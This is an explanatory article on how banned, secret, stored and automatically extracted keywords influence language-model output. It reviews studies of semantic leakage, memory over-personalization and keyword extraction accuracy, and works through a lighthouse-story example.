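If unrelated words leak into the output, a word that the prompt bans might leak as well. Banning a word is the reverse of requesting its inclusion, and a word search can check it just as easily. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, tested both kinds of instruction in November 2025, in prompts for marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts. Each prompt contained between 1 and 20 requirements:

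| Model | Avoided the listed words | Used the listed words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.6% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 89.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% | 93.7% |

The two best models almost always avoided the banned words, and newer models are probably at least as good. The weaker models were worse at avoiding words than at using them when told to, perhaps because a single use anywhere in the text breaks a ban. The test counted any compliance score of at least 0.5 as a success, so some texts may have passed despite containing a banned word.

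A ban can also affect words that it doesn't mention. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on 194 Italian cards from Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without using several related words on the card. When the prompt didn't mention the ban, at most 34% of the descriptions avoided all the banned words and their relatives. When it did, Gemma 3 succeeded on 91% of cards, while gpt-oss-20b succeeded on 97% with reasoning before its answer and 72% without. Only 82% of the descriptions that human players improvised complied with the same strict rule.

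The researchers also tried blocking the banned words during generation. Human players guessed the right word from 38% of these descriptions, compared with 23% when models were only told to avoid the words. The researchers suspect that the instruction makes a model too cautious, so it writes a vague description. The percentages fit 24 correct guesses out of 63 and 15 out of 64, so the difference could still be chance, although two models that acted as guessers also mostly did better with the blocked versions. But when one card banned the phrase "per la miseria", the simpler blocking method removed 2,171 tokens, because it also blocked unrelated words that begin with "per" or "la", such as "larghezza" (width).

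### Secret words

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secret words and tried to pick the one that matched a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

None of the stories contained the secret word, so every model passed the word search. But when the secret was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a slender stringed instrument of glowing wood and had a character tighten its strings. When it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. The table shows how often the reader chose the right story, first with the ordinary instruction and then with a stronger one to avoid all related themes and imagery:

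| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid everything related |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

Scores far below 50% also reveal the secret. With the stronger instruction, most models wrote about something so remote from the word that the reader regularly chose the other story. When asked to hide "patience", Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives at over ninety miles an hour. A reader who reversed every choice would have been right about GPT-5.4's stories 91% of the time. The stronger instruction did almost eliminate correct direct guesses. Given up to 20 attempts, the reader named the word in 45 of 210 trials with the ordinary instruction and in only 2 of 210 with the stronger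 one.

A single story is weak evidence. When Sonnet 4.6 had to avoid everything related to its secret word, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those for "copper" and "entropy". When the secret word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. A reader of the whole set could have worked out that word by elimination, but a single lighthouse story would have misled them.

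The effect depends on how much freedom the model has. Secrets were not detectable in short jokes, largely because models kept telling the same ones. Opus 4.6 told a joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4's secrets were detectable. The choice of words also mattered. With nouns drawn at random from a frequency list, the reader's accuracy on Opus 4.6's stories fell from 78% to 63%. The researchers didn't formally test human readers, who might notice less.

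Telling Llama 4 to focus on a different word reduced detection of the real secret to 51%, but the reader could then detect the decoy 71% of the time. For someone who wants a story without lighthouses, leaving the word out of the prompt and checking the result may be safer than banning it.

### OpenAI's goblins

In the cases so far, the word or idea that influenced the output was in the prompt. A model can also pick up a habit in training that a prompt then brings out. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

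After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its verbal habits and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase didn't seem serious at the time. With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more frequent, and the company traced many of them to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy".

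That setting's prompt described a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor and told the model to undercut pretension through playful language. The passages that OpenAI published don't mention any creatures. Nerdy conversations accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as in other conversations.

The prompt alone didn't explain the rise from one model to the next, so OpenAI examined the reinforcement learning behind the personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. Training applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions of the creatures became more common in answers with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers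 without it.

OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped spread the habit. The reward favoured some playful answers that happened to mention goblins, the model then produced more such answers, and some of these became examples for further training. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples, along with suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

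OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees who tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, immediately noticed the goblin references. OpenAI then added an instruction against them to the developer prompt, which Codex sends with the user's request. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who wanted the references back.

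Training created the habit, and the Nerdy prompt made it much more visible. When OpenAI retired the personality, mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell without a new model, which shows how much the prompt contributed. But GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting and still mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on that prompt. The developer instruction also changed only the prompt, and OpenAI gives no figures for how well it worked. The evidence that the reward played a role is good, but OpenAI doesn't report training a comparison model without that reward, so the size of its effect is unknown.

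### Stored facts about the user

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can store facts about a user and add them to the prompts of later conversations. This helps when a vegetarian asks for a recipe, but it also adds many potentially irrelevant words to every other prompt. In an interview for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one user reported that old questions about combustion had resurfaced in unrelated course material. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when asked for a finance definition, brought up the user's inheritance, stress and grandparent's death. Other models answered a neutral question with personal advice or added mental health resources after a correct answer.

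The largest of these tests is by Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*. They gave 18 models 200 questions, each with a set of 4 to 16 stored facts that included irrelevant ones from other areas of life. A judge model decided whether those facts had inappropriately influenced the answer. The median failure rate was 53%. A separate set of 100 questions tested whether models used stored facts when they should:

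| Model | Let irrelevant facts influence the answer | Failed to use relevant facts fully |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 91% | 12% |

GPT-4o's low leakage is less impressive because it also fails to use half the facts it needs. Claude Opus 4.5 does fairly well at both avoiding leakage and using the facts it needs.

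The researchers measured the 53% failure rate on combinations of facts and questions that a search program had found to make other models fail, and they counted a failure if at least one of three answers was bad. The figure is therefore not an estimate for everyday conversations. If all questions were equally hard and the three answers independent, it would correspond to a 22% failure rate for a single answer. Some questions are harder than others, so the single-answer rate is probably higher.

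When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped the stored facts between questions, the failure rate fell by a factor of 2 to 12. An irrelevant fact seems to leak mostly when it shares something with the question, such as a phrase or a broad theme. In some failures, the model applied the user's own attributes to another person in the question, much as Henry's koalas affected Michael's dinner.

Systems that select which facts to add can make the problem worse by selecting too many. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions unrelated to the user's stored interests. Without stored facts, models scored almost 100 out of 100 for avoiding unnecessary personal references, as expected, since they had none to make. With four different memory systems, the scores were between 25 and 78. The systems retrieved facts even when none were relevant, and the models gave the retrieved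 text more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. This is consistent with the lower scores, though attention doesn't prove influence.

People are much better than language models at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to fall asleep to. An assistant that relies on the stored preference may recommend fast tracks. When a preference should have been ignored, people ignored it 86% of the time and four models only 6% to 38%. The researchers report that more capable models did worse. That holds for DeepSeek-V3 (38%), GPT-4.1 (28%) and GPT-5 (12%), but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest, at 6%.

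Irrelevant facts can also make answers less accurate. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding a user profile significantly changed the scores of 11 of 15 models on a test of emotional understanding, nearly always for the worse. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that including irrelevant facts about the user in the prompt caused medium-to-large changes in four models' written reasoning, beyond the models' ordinary variation. *Principled Personas* (2025) gave models personas with an irrelevant name or favourite colour. This significantly affected performance on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the detail, though on a few tasks the effect was positive.

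The simplest remedy is to add fewer facts, but that also removes useful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues tried adding only facts that were similar enough to the question. At the strictest threshold, the average leakage failure rate fell from 50% to 0%, while failures to use relevant facts rose from 20% to 97%. Having another model choose the facts was a better compromise: leakage failures fell to 31%, and failures to use relevant facts rose from 19% to 27%. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept all the facts but grouped them by area of life. This reduced leakage by a modest 8.8% on average across seven models, without making the facts less useful.

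### Using irrelevant words on purpose

If irrelevant words influence the output, a user can choose them for their effect. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that improve a model's answers without mentioning the task. One model wrote 24 candidates built around elements such as a persona, a ritual or a tone, and a filter rejected any that used the task's vocabulary. A program tested the rest, and the model rewrote the best five into new candidates for three further rounds. With the winning prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73% on seven benchmarks, compared with 60% with a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, did not improve.

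The same search found prompts that made models choose the first answer option more often than the direct command "Always pick the first answer" did. The search had built these prompts around the theme of coming first, so they weren't entirely irrelevant. They seem to work by leakage, meaning that the idea of being first affects the choice even without an instruction to pick the first option.

Random words can also make a model's answers more varied. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, wrote 100 requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors" and sent each one to a model 100 times. Each request produced 1,000 names, but for a typical request Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave only 16 different ones. Putting a new random word in front of each request raised this to 18. The number rose more for Mistral Large, from 21 to 26, and for the small Gemma 3 4B, from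 18 to 35.

This need not be semantic leakage, because meaningless strings such as "askfjiwubrc" also increased variety in Gemma 3. Perhaps any change at the start of the prompt is enough to produce less common answers. It is unclear whether strings and words work equally well, because their published averages are identical to the last digit, which may be a copying error.

A random fact has a more obvious effect if the prompt tells the model to use it. In *How Context Injection Shapes Creativity in LLM-Generated Alternative Uses*, Wong, Goes and colleagues asked four models for new uses of everyday objects. Random facts raised the average novelty rating from 69 to 85 out of 100. Facts about things chosen to be as unlike the object as possible produced the widest range of categories. The same four models wrote and rated the answers, and some of the novelty is doubtful. For example, a model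 given a fact about the virginal, a small type of harpsichord, suggested plucking its strings with a fork, but added that this wouldn't sound like the instrument.

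## How keywords are extracted automatically and where extraction fails

In most of the experiments so far, people or researchers' scripts supplied the keywords. Many systems instead use a program to choose them from a text. If the program chooses badly, the model starts writing from keywords that don't reflect the intent.

### What the keywords are for

Keyword extraction developed around libraries and search engines, which need a few words to file a document under. Those words can also serve as a very short summary. *Automatic keyphrase extraction and annotation* (Guseva and Mitrofanova, 2026) describes experiments from the 1980s in which people understood speech heard through white noise better if they had seen its keywords beforehand.

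Steering adds other uses for keyword extraction. Training a model to follow keywords requires thousands of texts with matching keywords, and extracting the keywords from existing texts is much cheaper than paying people to write them. A program may also shorten a long request to its keywords before passing it to a search engine or a second model. In *MUDY*, Kang and Yoon (2026) mention retrieval-augmented generation as a use, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to a model's prompt.

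Extracted keywords can also help people reply in conversation. *Controllable Response Generation for Assistive Use-cases* (Kumar, Su and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for people with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away movement and speech. The system suggests keywords based on the conversation, the user picks one, and a model writes a reply around it.

### Ranking words in a graph

Mihalcea and Tarau (2004), in *TextRank*, adapted the method that Google used to rank web pages. It needs no training data:

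1. The program labels each word's part of speech and keeps only nouns and adjectives.
2. It links two words if they occur close together, at most 2 to 10 words apart depending on the setting.
3. It gives every word a score of 1, then recalculates the scores until they stop changing.
4. It keeps the top third of the words and joins any that stand next to each other in the text into phrases.

The score of word $i$ depends on the words linked to it, $N(i)$:

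$$S(i) = 0.15 + 0.85 \sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{S(j)}{|N(j)|}$$

TextRank divides each word's score equally among its neighbours, so a word with many neighbours usually scores well. The highest-scoring words can therefore differ from the most frequent ones. In one short mathematical abstract, "systems" appeared most often (four times), but "numbers" and "inequations" scored highest.

For the same abstract, TextRank returned "natural numbers", while the human indexers had written "set of natural numbers". TextRank could not have produced their phrase because it joins only adjacent nouns and adjectives, and "of" is neither.

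### Comparing meanings

KeyBERT, a popular free program by Maarten Grootendorst, looks for the words closest in meaning to the whole text. It uses BERT, a language model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Grootendorst's tutorial, *Keyword Extraction with BERT*, builds the method from scratch. The tutorial's program lists every word in the text except stop words (common words such as "the"), converts each word and the whole text into numbers, and returns the five words whose numbers are most similar to the text's.

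It can return phrases too, but the best matches tend to repeat each other. One remedy comes from EmbedRank, an earlier method introduced in *Simple Unsupervised Keyphrase Extraction using Sentence Embeddings*. The program picks keywords one at a time and penalises each candidate $c$ for resembling those it has already chosen:

$$\text{score}(c) = (1-\lambda)\,\text{sim}(c, \text{document}) - \lambda \max_{s \in \text{chosen}} \text{sim}(c, s)$$

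A high $\lambda$ gives more varied keywords that represent the document less well.

The method does not detect where phrases begin and end. In a sample output for a passage about supervised learning, KeyBERT's documentation lists "algorithm analyzes", the end of a subject joined to its verb, just below "machine learning" and "supervised learning". The next entry, "learning function", was probably "learning a function" before the stop word filter removed the article.

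### Training a tagger

A tagger learns from texts with known keywords and then estimates the probability that each word in a new text is a keyword. In *KPEval* (Wu, Yin and Chang, 2023), a BERT tagger was precise but missed many keywords. On news articles, it returned only 2.3 keywords on average. Its keywords scored 0.74 for quality and 0.46 for how well they covered the editors' keywords, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for similar meaning.

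### Asking a language model

A developer can also ask a chatbot for keywords. Chataut, Shrestha Gurung and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Study of Domain Driven Terms Extraction Using Large Language Models*, told models to act as experts in keyword extraction and identify a text's main ideas, concepts, entities or themes. A prompt can be more specific about which kinds of keywords matter. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a study of texts on climate adaptation, gave worked examples to GPT-5 mini and told it to identify actors, metrics and actions relevant to the question. The researchers annotated 195 texts by hand to check the results.

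PromptRank takes candidate phrases from the text, puts each into a template such as "This book mainly talks about", and ranks them by the probability a language model assigns to them there. It can therefore return only phrases that occur in the text, unlike a chatbot, which can generate others.

### How accurate they are

Researchers usually compare the extracted keywords with a list chosen by people. If a program extracts $k$ keywords, the human list has $n$, and $m$ of them match, the usual score is:

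$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{k+n}$$

The $F_1$ score combines precision ($m/k$, the share of extracted keywords that are right) with recall ($m/n$, the share of the human list that the program found). Suppose a person would choose "grandmother", "log" and "lighthouse" for the lighthouse request, and a program returns "lighthouse", "storm" and "1962". Only "lighthouse" matches, so precision, recall and $F_1$ are all 33%.

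That would be a respectable result in published tests. Kang and Yoon compared many extractors on four collections, scoring each one's top 15 keywords. They did not include KeyBERT, but EmbedRank also ranks phrases by their similarity to the document:

| Extractor | News (DUC2001) | How-to articles (WikiHow) | Scientific papers (NUS) | Scientific abstracts (SemEval2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextRank | 18.8% | 6.7% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
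| YAKE (word statistics) | 14.3% | 21.1% | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| EmbedRank with BERT | 13.6% | 5.8% | 8.1% | 36.7% |
| PromptRank with Gemma 2 | 33.6% | 21.4% | 23.3% | 41.6% |
| MUDY with Gemma 2 | 36.0% | 23.5% | 24.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5, asked for 15 keyphrases | 23.8% | 12.8% | 23.4% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5, choosing from a list | 34.0% | 15.5% | 20.2% | 40.4% |

MUDY, the researchers' own method, extends PromptRank by giving more weight to the text around each candidate keyword. It performs slightly better than PromptRank on news and barely better on abstracts.

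The scores understate how well the extractors perform, partly because of how they are calculated. The news articles have eight reference keywords on average, so an extractor that had to return fifteen would score only about 70% even if it found all eight. PromptRank's 33.6% means it found roughly four of the eight. On WikiHow, 36% of the reference phrases don't occur in the article, so a program that copies from the text cannot match them.

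No extractor is best on every dataset. YAKE, which uses only features such as word frequency and position, nearly matched PromptRank on how-to articles. *Letting the Data Speak* (2026) also found that statistical methods had the highest precision in their top five keywords on a crowdsourced collection, ahead of GPT-4o.

Scores from different papers are not comparable. Kang and Yoon reported a score of 1.8% for TextRank's top five keywords on the NUS papers, while *ERU-KG* (2025) reported 11.6% on a collection of the same name. Only Kang and Yoon counted reference phrases that were absent from the text, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

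### Why exact matching understates some extractors

All the figures in the table come from exact matching. The program reduces words to their stems, so "networks" matches "network", but a synonym counts as an error. *Meaning in Order, Order in Meaning* (Venturini and Kinkel, 2026) gives an example in which the model gets no credit for returning "deep learning" because the human list contains "neural networks" instead.

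Exact-match scoring penalizes systems that choose their own wording the most. When Kang and Yoon gave GPT-5 a list of noun phrases from the text to choose from, its score on news rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. Some of that gain may reflect better choices, but some probably comes from using the article's own phrases, which are more likely to match the keywords people chose. *A Review of Keyphrase Extraction* (2019) describes exact matching as a lower bound on the score a human judge would give, since a judge would accept every exact match and perhaps some synonyms.

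Scores also depend on the human reference list. Chataut and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's keywords with the reference keywords and measured the share of all distinct keywords that appeared in both lists. It was 0.64 for computer science abstracts and 0.21 for biomedical ones. They attribute the lower biomedical scores partly to short reference lists, which meant that even sensible extra keywords counted as errors. An overlap of 0.64 corresponds to an $F_1$ of about 78%, far above anything in the table, so they may have matched keywords less strictly.

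Newer scores compare the meanings of phrases instead of requiring exact matches. Wu and colleagues had people rate thousands of extracted phrases and found that a meaning-based score agreed with the ratings considerably better than exact matching did. Yet 75 of the 76 recent papers they reviewed used exact matching, and 51 used nothing else. *Attention Expansion* (2026) still relied on exact matching.

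Scores based on meaning can be too generous. In a worked example by Venturini and Kinkel, the human list is "neural networks", "machine translation" and "deep learning". The vague phrase "AI systems" scores 0.67 out of 1, the same as "neural computation". A model that produces these two phrases and one exact match scores 0.78, compared with 0.33 under exact matching. The lower score may better reflect how useful the keywords are for steering, because a second model given "AI systems" could write about almost anything in the field.

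### CTRLsum from start to finish

CTRLsum, the keyword-controlled summariser by He and colleagues, has an unusually well-documented extraction pipeline. It gets its keywords differently during training than during use.

During training, the program has both the article and a human-written summary of it:

1. It selects the sentences of the article that have the most wording in common with the summary.
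2. In those sentences, it finds the longest runs of words that also occur in the summary.
3. It removes duplicates and stop words. The remaining words are the keywords.
4. It puts them in front of the article in their original order, with a vertical bar between words from different sentences.
5. It randomly deletes some of the keywords, and the model learns to write the summary from what is left.

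This produces far more keywords than a method such as TextRank would, because it keeps most of the content words that the summary shares with the article. He and colleagues chose this deliberately, because the model learns not to ignore keywords if they reliably appear in the summary during training. The random deletion keeps the model from relying on them so heavily that it rarely uses words that aren't keywords.

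When somebody uses the system, there is no human summary to consult, so a BERT tagger has to guess the keywords. It learned from the keywords that the training procedure had extracted. For each word in a new article, it estimates the probability $q$ that the word is a keyword. The program takes the $n$ sentences with the highest average $q$, then keeps the words in them whose $q$ exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, up to a maximum number:

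| Collection | Sentences ($n$) | Threshold ($\varepsilon$) | Maximum keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 10 | 0.25 | 30 |
| Scientific papers | 10 | 0.15 | 40 |
| Patents | 5 | 0.15 | 30 |

He and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best summaries on a separate set of documents. The exact values mattered little, since ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that two texts share, stayed between about 22.4 and 23.0 across all the settings they tried for news.

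A user can replace the tagger's keywords, add to them or change how many the system takes. More keywords lead to longer summaries, so an extractor that returns too many words also makes the summary longer.

### Keywords taken from the answer

The two procedures give the model different kinds of evidence. Let $x$ be the article and $y$ the summary. In training, the keywords depend on both, but in use they can depend only on the article:

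$$\text{training: } p(y \mid x, k(x, y)) \qquad \text{use: } p(y \mid x, \hat{k}(x))$$

During training, the model is given the keyword "storm" only if the correct summary contains that word, so it learns to treat every keyword as certain to belong in the summary. In use, the keywords are words to which a tagger gave a probability above 0.25. If the tagger's estimates are accurate, a word just over that threshold has about a one in four chance of being a keyword that the training procedure would have chosen.

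Randomly deleting keywords addresses only half of this problem. It teaches the model to cope with missing keywords, but training never adds false ones, so the model gets no practice at ignoring them. Mixing in some wrong keywords, or training on the tagger's own guesses, might help, though He and colleagues don't report trying either.

CTRLsum's news summaries scored 64.7 on ROUGE-1 with oracle keywords, which are taken from the human summary, and 45.7 with the tagger's keywords. Part of that gap is artificial, because oracle keywords supply the model with words that ROUGE then counts as matches. Human raters, who were not experts, rated the two kinds of summary almost equally.

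Kumar and colleagues faced the same problem in conversation. For training, they used KeyBERT to extract keywords from the real human reply. In use, that reply doesn't exist yet, so they tried two other ways to get keywords. One generated several possible replies and extracted keywords from those, while the other used a model trained to predict keywords directly from the conversation. Paid volunteers found the directly predicted keywords more relevant.

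A wrong guess does less harm in this system because the user sees the keywords before the model writes anything and can pick a different one. CTRLsum's tagger has no such check unless someone reviews the keywords it extracts.

### Five kinds of error

An extractor can go wrong in at least five ways. Apart from "hard problem", which comes from Wu and colleagues, these examples are invented:

| Error | What the text says | What the extractor returns |
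|---|---|---|
| Peripheral word chosen | A story about a grandmother, with a storm in it | "storm" |
| Central word missed | The same story | No "grandmother" |
| Phrase split | "NP-hard problem" | "hard problem" |
| Wrong sense | "She kept the log", meaning a daily record | "log", which the next model reads as timber |
| Negation lost | "No ghosts, please" | "ghosts" |

An extractor loses precision when it picks peripheral words and recall when it misses central ones. It can also miss words that are central to only part of a text. For example, in a news article about a marathon, PromptRank found "Marathon" but missed "Ethiopia" and "Kristiansen".

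Split phrases are common. Wu and colleagues asked people to rate whether extracted keywords faithfully reflected the document. For computer science papers, the raters approved 69% of the keywords from MultipartiteRank, a relative of TextRank, and 75% of those from GPT-3.5. For news, the figures were 83% and 97%. Although MultipartiteRank copies its keywords from the text, it can misrepresent the document by cutting a phrase in the wrong place. If "NP-hard problem" becomes "hard problem", the keyword suggests difficulty in general rather than the precisely defined class of problems the paper is about. Scores based on meaning may miss this error because the two phrases look so similar.

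These scores don't drop when a model reads a keyword in the wrong sense, because the extractor still returned the right word. But extraction removed the context that made the word's meaning clear. If "log" meant a written record in the source text, a current model would probably still understand it correctly next to "lighthouse", but it might well write about driftwood if the other keywords were "storm" and "beach".

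Lost negation is the most harmful of the five failures for steering, because it turns a ban into a request. The KeyBERT tutorial's code makes this error almost inevitable because it uses the standard English stop word list, which contains "no", "not" and "never". This hardly matters for a search engine, since someone looking for texts that mention ghosts may be happy to find one that rules them out.

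### How the grandmother disappears

Suppose the user who wants the lighthouse story sends this request:

> Please write a story about my grandmother. She kept the log at a lighthouse. A storm hit the lighthouse in 1962, and she wrote all night. The lighthouse lost its lamp in the storm of 1962, but she never missed an entry.

A simplified version of TextRank can process it by hand. It keeps nouns and years, and links each kept word to the next one in the same sentence. (The original would have dropped the year.) The formula above then gives these scores:

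| Word | Score |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 1.73 |
| lighthouse | 1.65 |
| storm | 1.23 |
| grandmother | 1.00 |
| story | 1.00 |
| lamp | 0.85 |
| night | 0.52 |
| entry | 0.52 |
| log | 0.50 |

The top third of the nine words is three keywords, which are "lighthouse, storm, 1962" in the order they appear in the request. "Grandmother" falls just below the cutoff and "log" ranks last, so a second model that receives only these keywords has no information about either.

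Every sentence of the request mentions the grandmother, but three of the four mentions are "she", and the program discards pronouns. If the user had written "my grandmother" each time, "grandmother" would have scored about 2.1 and ranked first. Guseva and Mitrofanova note that people often pick pronouns as keywords in literary texts, such as "I" in a first-person story. They also report that people tend to start their keyword lists with words from the beginning of a text, which here would have led them to the grandmother.

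## What a wrong keyword does to the text

A model given only the keywords "lighthouse, storm, 1962" might write about a young keeper. The old woman the user wanted the story to be about might appear in only one sentence, entering the wind speed in the log.

The model could have written the same story from the right keywords if it had used "grandmother" and "log" only in that one sentence. It would then have given correct keywords too little weight, whereas with "lighthouse, storm, 1962" it followed wrong ones. Making the model follow its keywords more closely would help when they are right, but when they are wrong, the story might lose even the old woman.

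### The oracle test

To find out which fault it is, replace the extracted keywords with oracle keywords, which a person picks from the user's request, and generate again:

1. Generate, say, 20 stories from the extracted keywords.
2. Generate 20 more from the same number of oracle keywords, with the same model, settings and instructions.
3. Mix the stories and ask readers who know the original request which ones are about the right subject.

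If 1 story passes with the extracted keywords and 19 pass with the oracle keywords, extraction was the problem. If the counts are 1 and 2, the model is neglecting even correct keywords. Counts such as 1 and 13 point to both faults. The comparison needs more than one story of each kind because the model may include the grandmother by chance.

The oracle keywords should come from the request, because keywords taken from a finished text would give away part of the answer. *Salient Information Prompting to Steer Content in Prompt-based Abstractive Summarization* (Xu, Karim and colleagues, 2024) gave Claude Instant phrases from the human summary that did not occur in the article. On news, the ROUGE-1 score for word overlap rose from 42.0 to 50.0, but a score for agreement with the article fell from 82.3 to 78.8. On scientific papers, the agreement score fell from 60.0 to 45.9. These keywords would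 have looked like a clear improvement if ROUGE had been the only measure.

### How often the text fits the intent

The oracle test compares two quantities in a simple formula. Let $e$ be the extraction error rate, here the share of requests for which the extractor gets the main keyword wrong. Let $c$ be the chance that the text fits the user's intent when the keyword is correct, and $r$ the chance that it fits anyway when the keyword is wrong. A correct keyword occurs in a share $1-e$ of requests and a wrong one in a share $e$, so:

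$$P(\text{on intent}) = (1-e)\,c + e\,r$$

The rate for oracle keywords is simply $c$, because $e$ is then zero. Here are two invented systems with the same extractor, one with a model that follows keywords loosely and one with a model that follows them closely:

| | Loose model | Obedient model |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction error rate, $e$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Compliance with a correct keyword, $c$ | 0.70 | 0.98 |
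| Recovery from a wrong keyword, $r$ | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Texts that fit the intent | 62% | 79.4% |
| Failures after a correct keyword, $(1-e)(1-c)$ | 24% | 1.6% |
| Failures after a wrong keyword, $e(1-r)$ | 14% | 19% |
| Share of failures due to extraction | 37% | 92% |

The obedient model is better overall, but nearly all its remaining failures are caused by extraction errors. Halving the extraction error rate would raise the obedient model's on-intent rate by 9.3 percentage points and the loose model's by 4.

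"Due to extraction" means only that the keyword was wrong. Oracle keywords would not rescue all of those texts, because the loose model also fails 30% of the time with correct keywords. The improvement in the oracle test is:

$$c - \big[(1-e)\,c + e\,r\big] = e\,(c-r)$$

That is 8 points for the loose model, although 14% of its texts failed after a wrong keyword. For the obedient model it is 18.6 points, almost the full 19.

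### Random, spurious and misleading keywords

The simplest experiment replaces a good keyword with a random one. In *Keywords and Instances*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a system to rephrase questions using a keyword. For "What one exercise will help me lose belly fat?", TextRank extracted "belly fat", and the system produced a question about the best exercise to lose belly fat. With the random keyword "disposable", it produced "Can one-off exercise lose belly fat?" This question is still about belly fat, but its meaning has changed. It doesn't contain the word "disposable", so a search for that word would miss the keyword's effect. The researchers published only this one example, so it doesn't show how often random keywords do this.

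A system can also leave out an unhelpful keyword for reasons unrelated to the keyword's meaning. The system in *Template Controllable keywords-to-text Generation* (Mishra, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2020) takes keywords and a template of parts of speech. Given "president", "begin", "work" and "great", with a template for an article, a noun, a verb and another noun, it wrote "the president began work" whatever the order of the keywords. When "great" came first, one comparison system wrote "the great president work". The researchers present their system's omission of "great" as an ability to ignore spurious keywords, but the template had no place for an adjective, so it would have excluded a useful one too.

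The largest of these experiments is by RRV, Tyagi and colleagues (2024), in *Chaos with Keywords*. They collected 500 sets of keywords that suggest something false, such as "Lionel Messi, 2014 FIFA World Cup, Golden Boot", and asked five models for a factual statement using each set. (The Golden Boot, for the top scorer, went to James Rodríguez.) All five wrote that Messi had won it. Google's Gemini checked the statements, and its verdicts agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 100. The researchers also tried 50 sets of sound keywords:

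| Model | True statements, sound keywords | True statements, misleading keywords |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 51.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 84% | 42.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 23.2% |
| Orca 2 13B | 88% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 82% | 8.8% |

Lack of knowledge explains only some of the errors. When RRV and colleagues asked the models directly about 20 of the facts, such as who won the Golden Boot in 2014, every model answered at least 13 correctly, and GPT-3.5 answered all 20 correctly.

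Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, suggest that this happens because each phrase in a prompt brings up associations from training, and the strongest can determine the answer even when another part of the prompt rules it out. One prompt describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the act All-Stars. Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart both fit the first clue, and the second excludes Clapton, but the model still chose him. The researchers also trained three models further on facts about invented people. The more often a fact appeared with one person, the more the models later favoured that person when a question mentioned that fact.

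Keywords that nearly fit may be the most misleading. RRV and colleagues sorted GPT-3.5's 243 false statements and found that 53% came from sets of related keywords in which only one didn't fit, as in the Messi example. Only 9% came from sets in which none of the three fit together. They conclude that related keywords are harder for the model, but they sorted only its failures. If most of the 500 sets were of the first kind, most failures would be too, even if those sets were no harder. This matters for extraction because an extractor takes its wrong keywords from the user's own text, so they are usually related to the subject.

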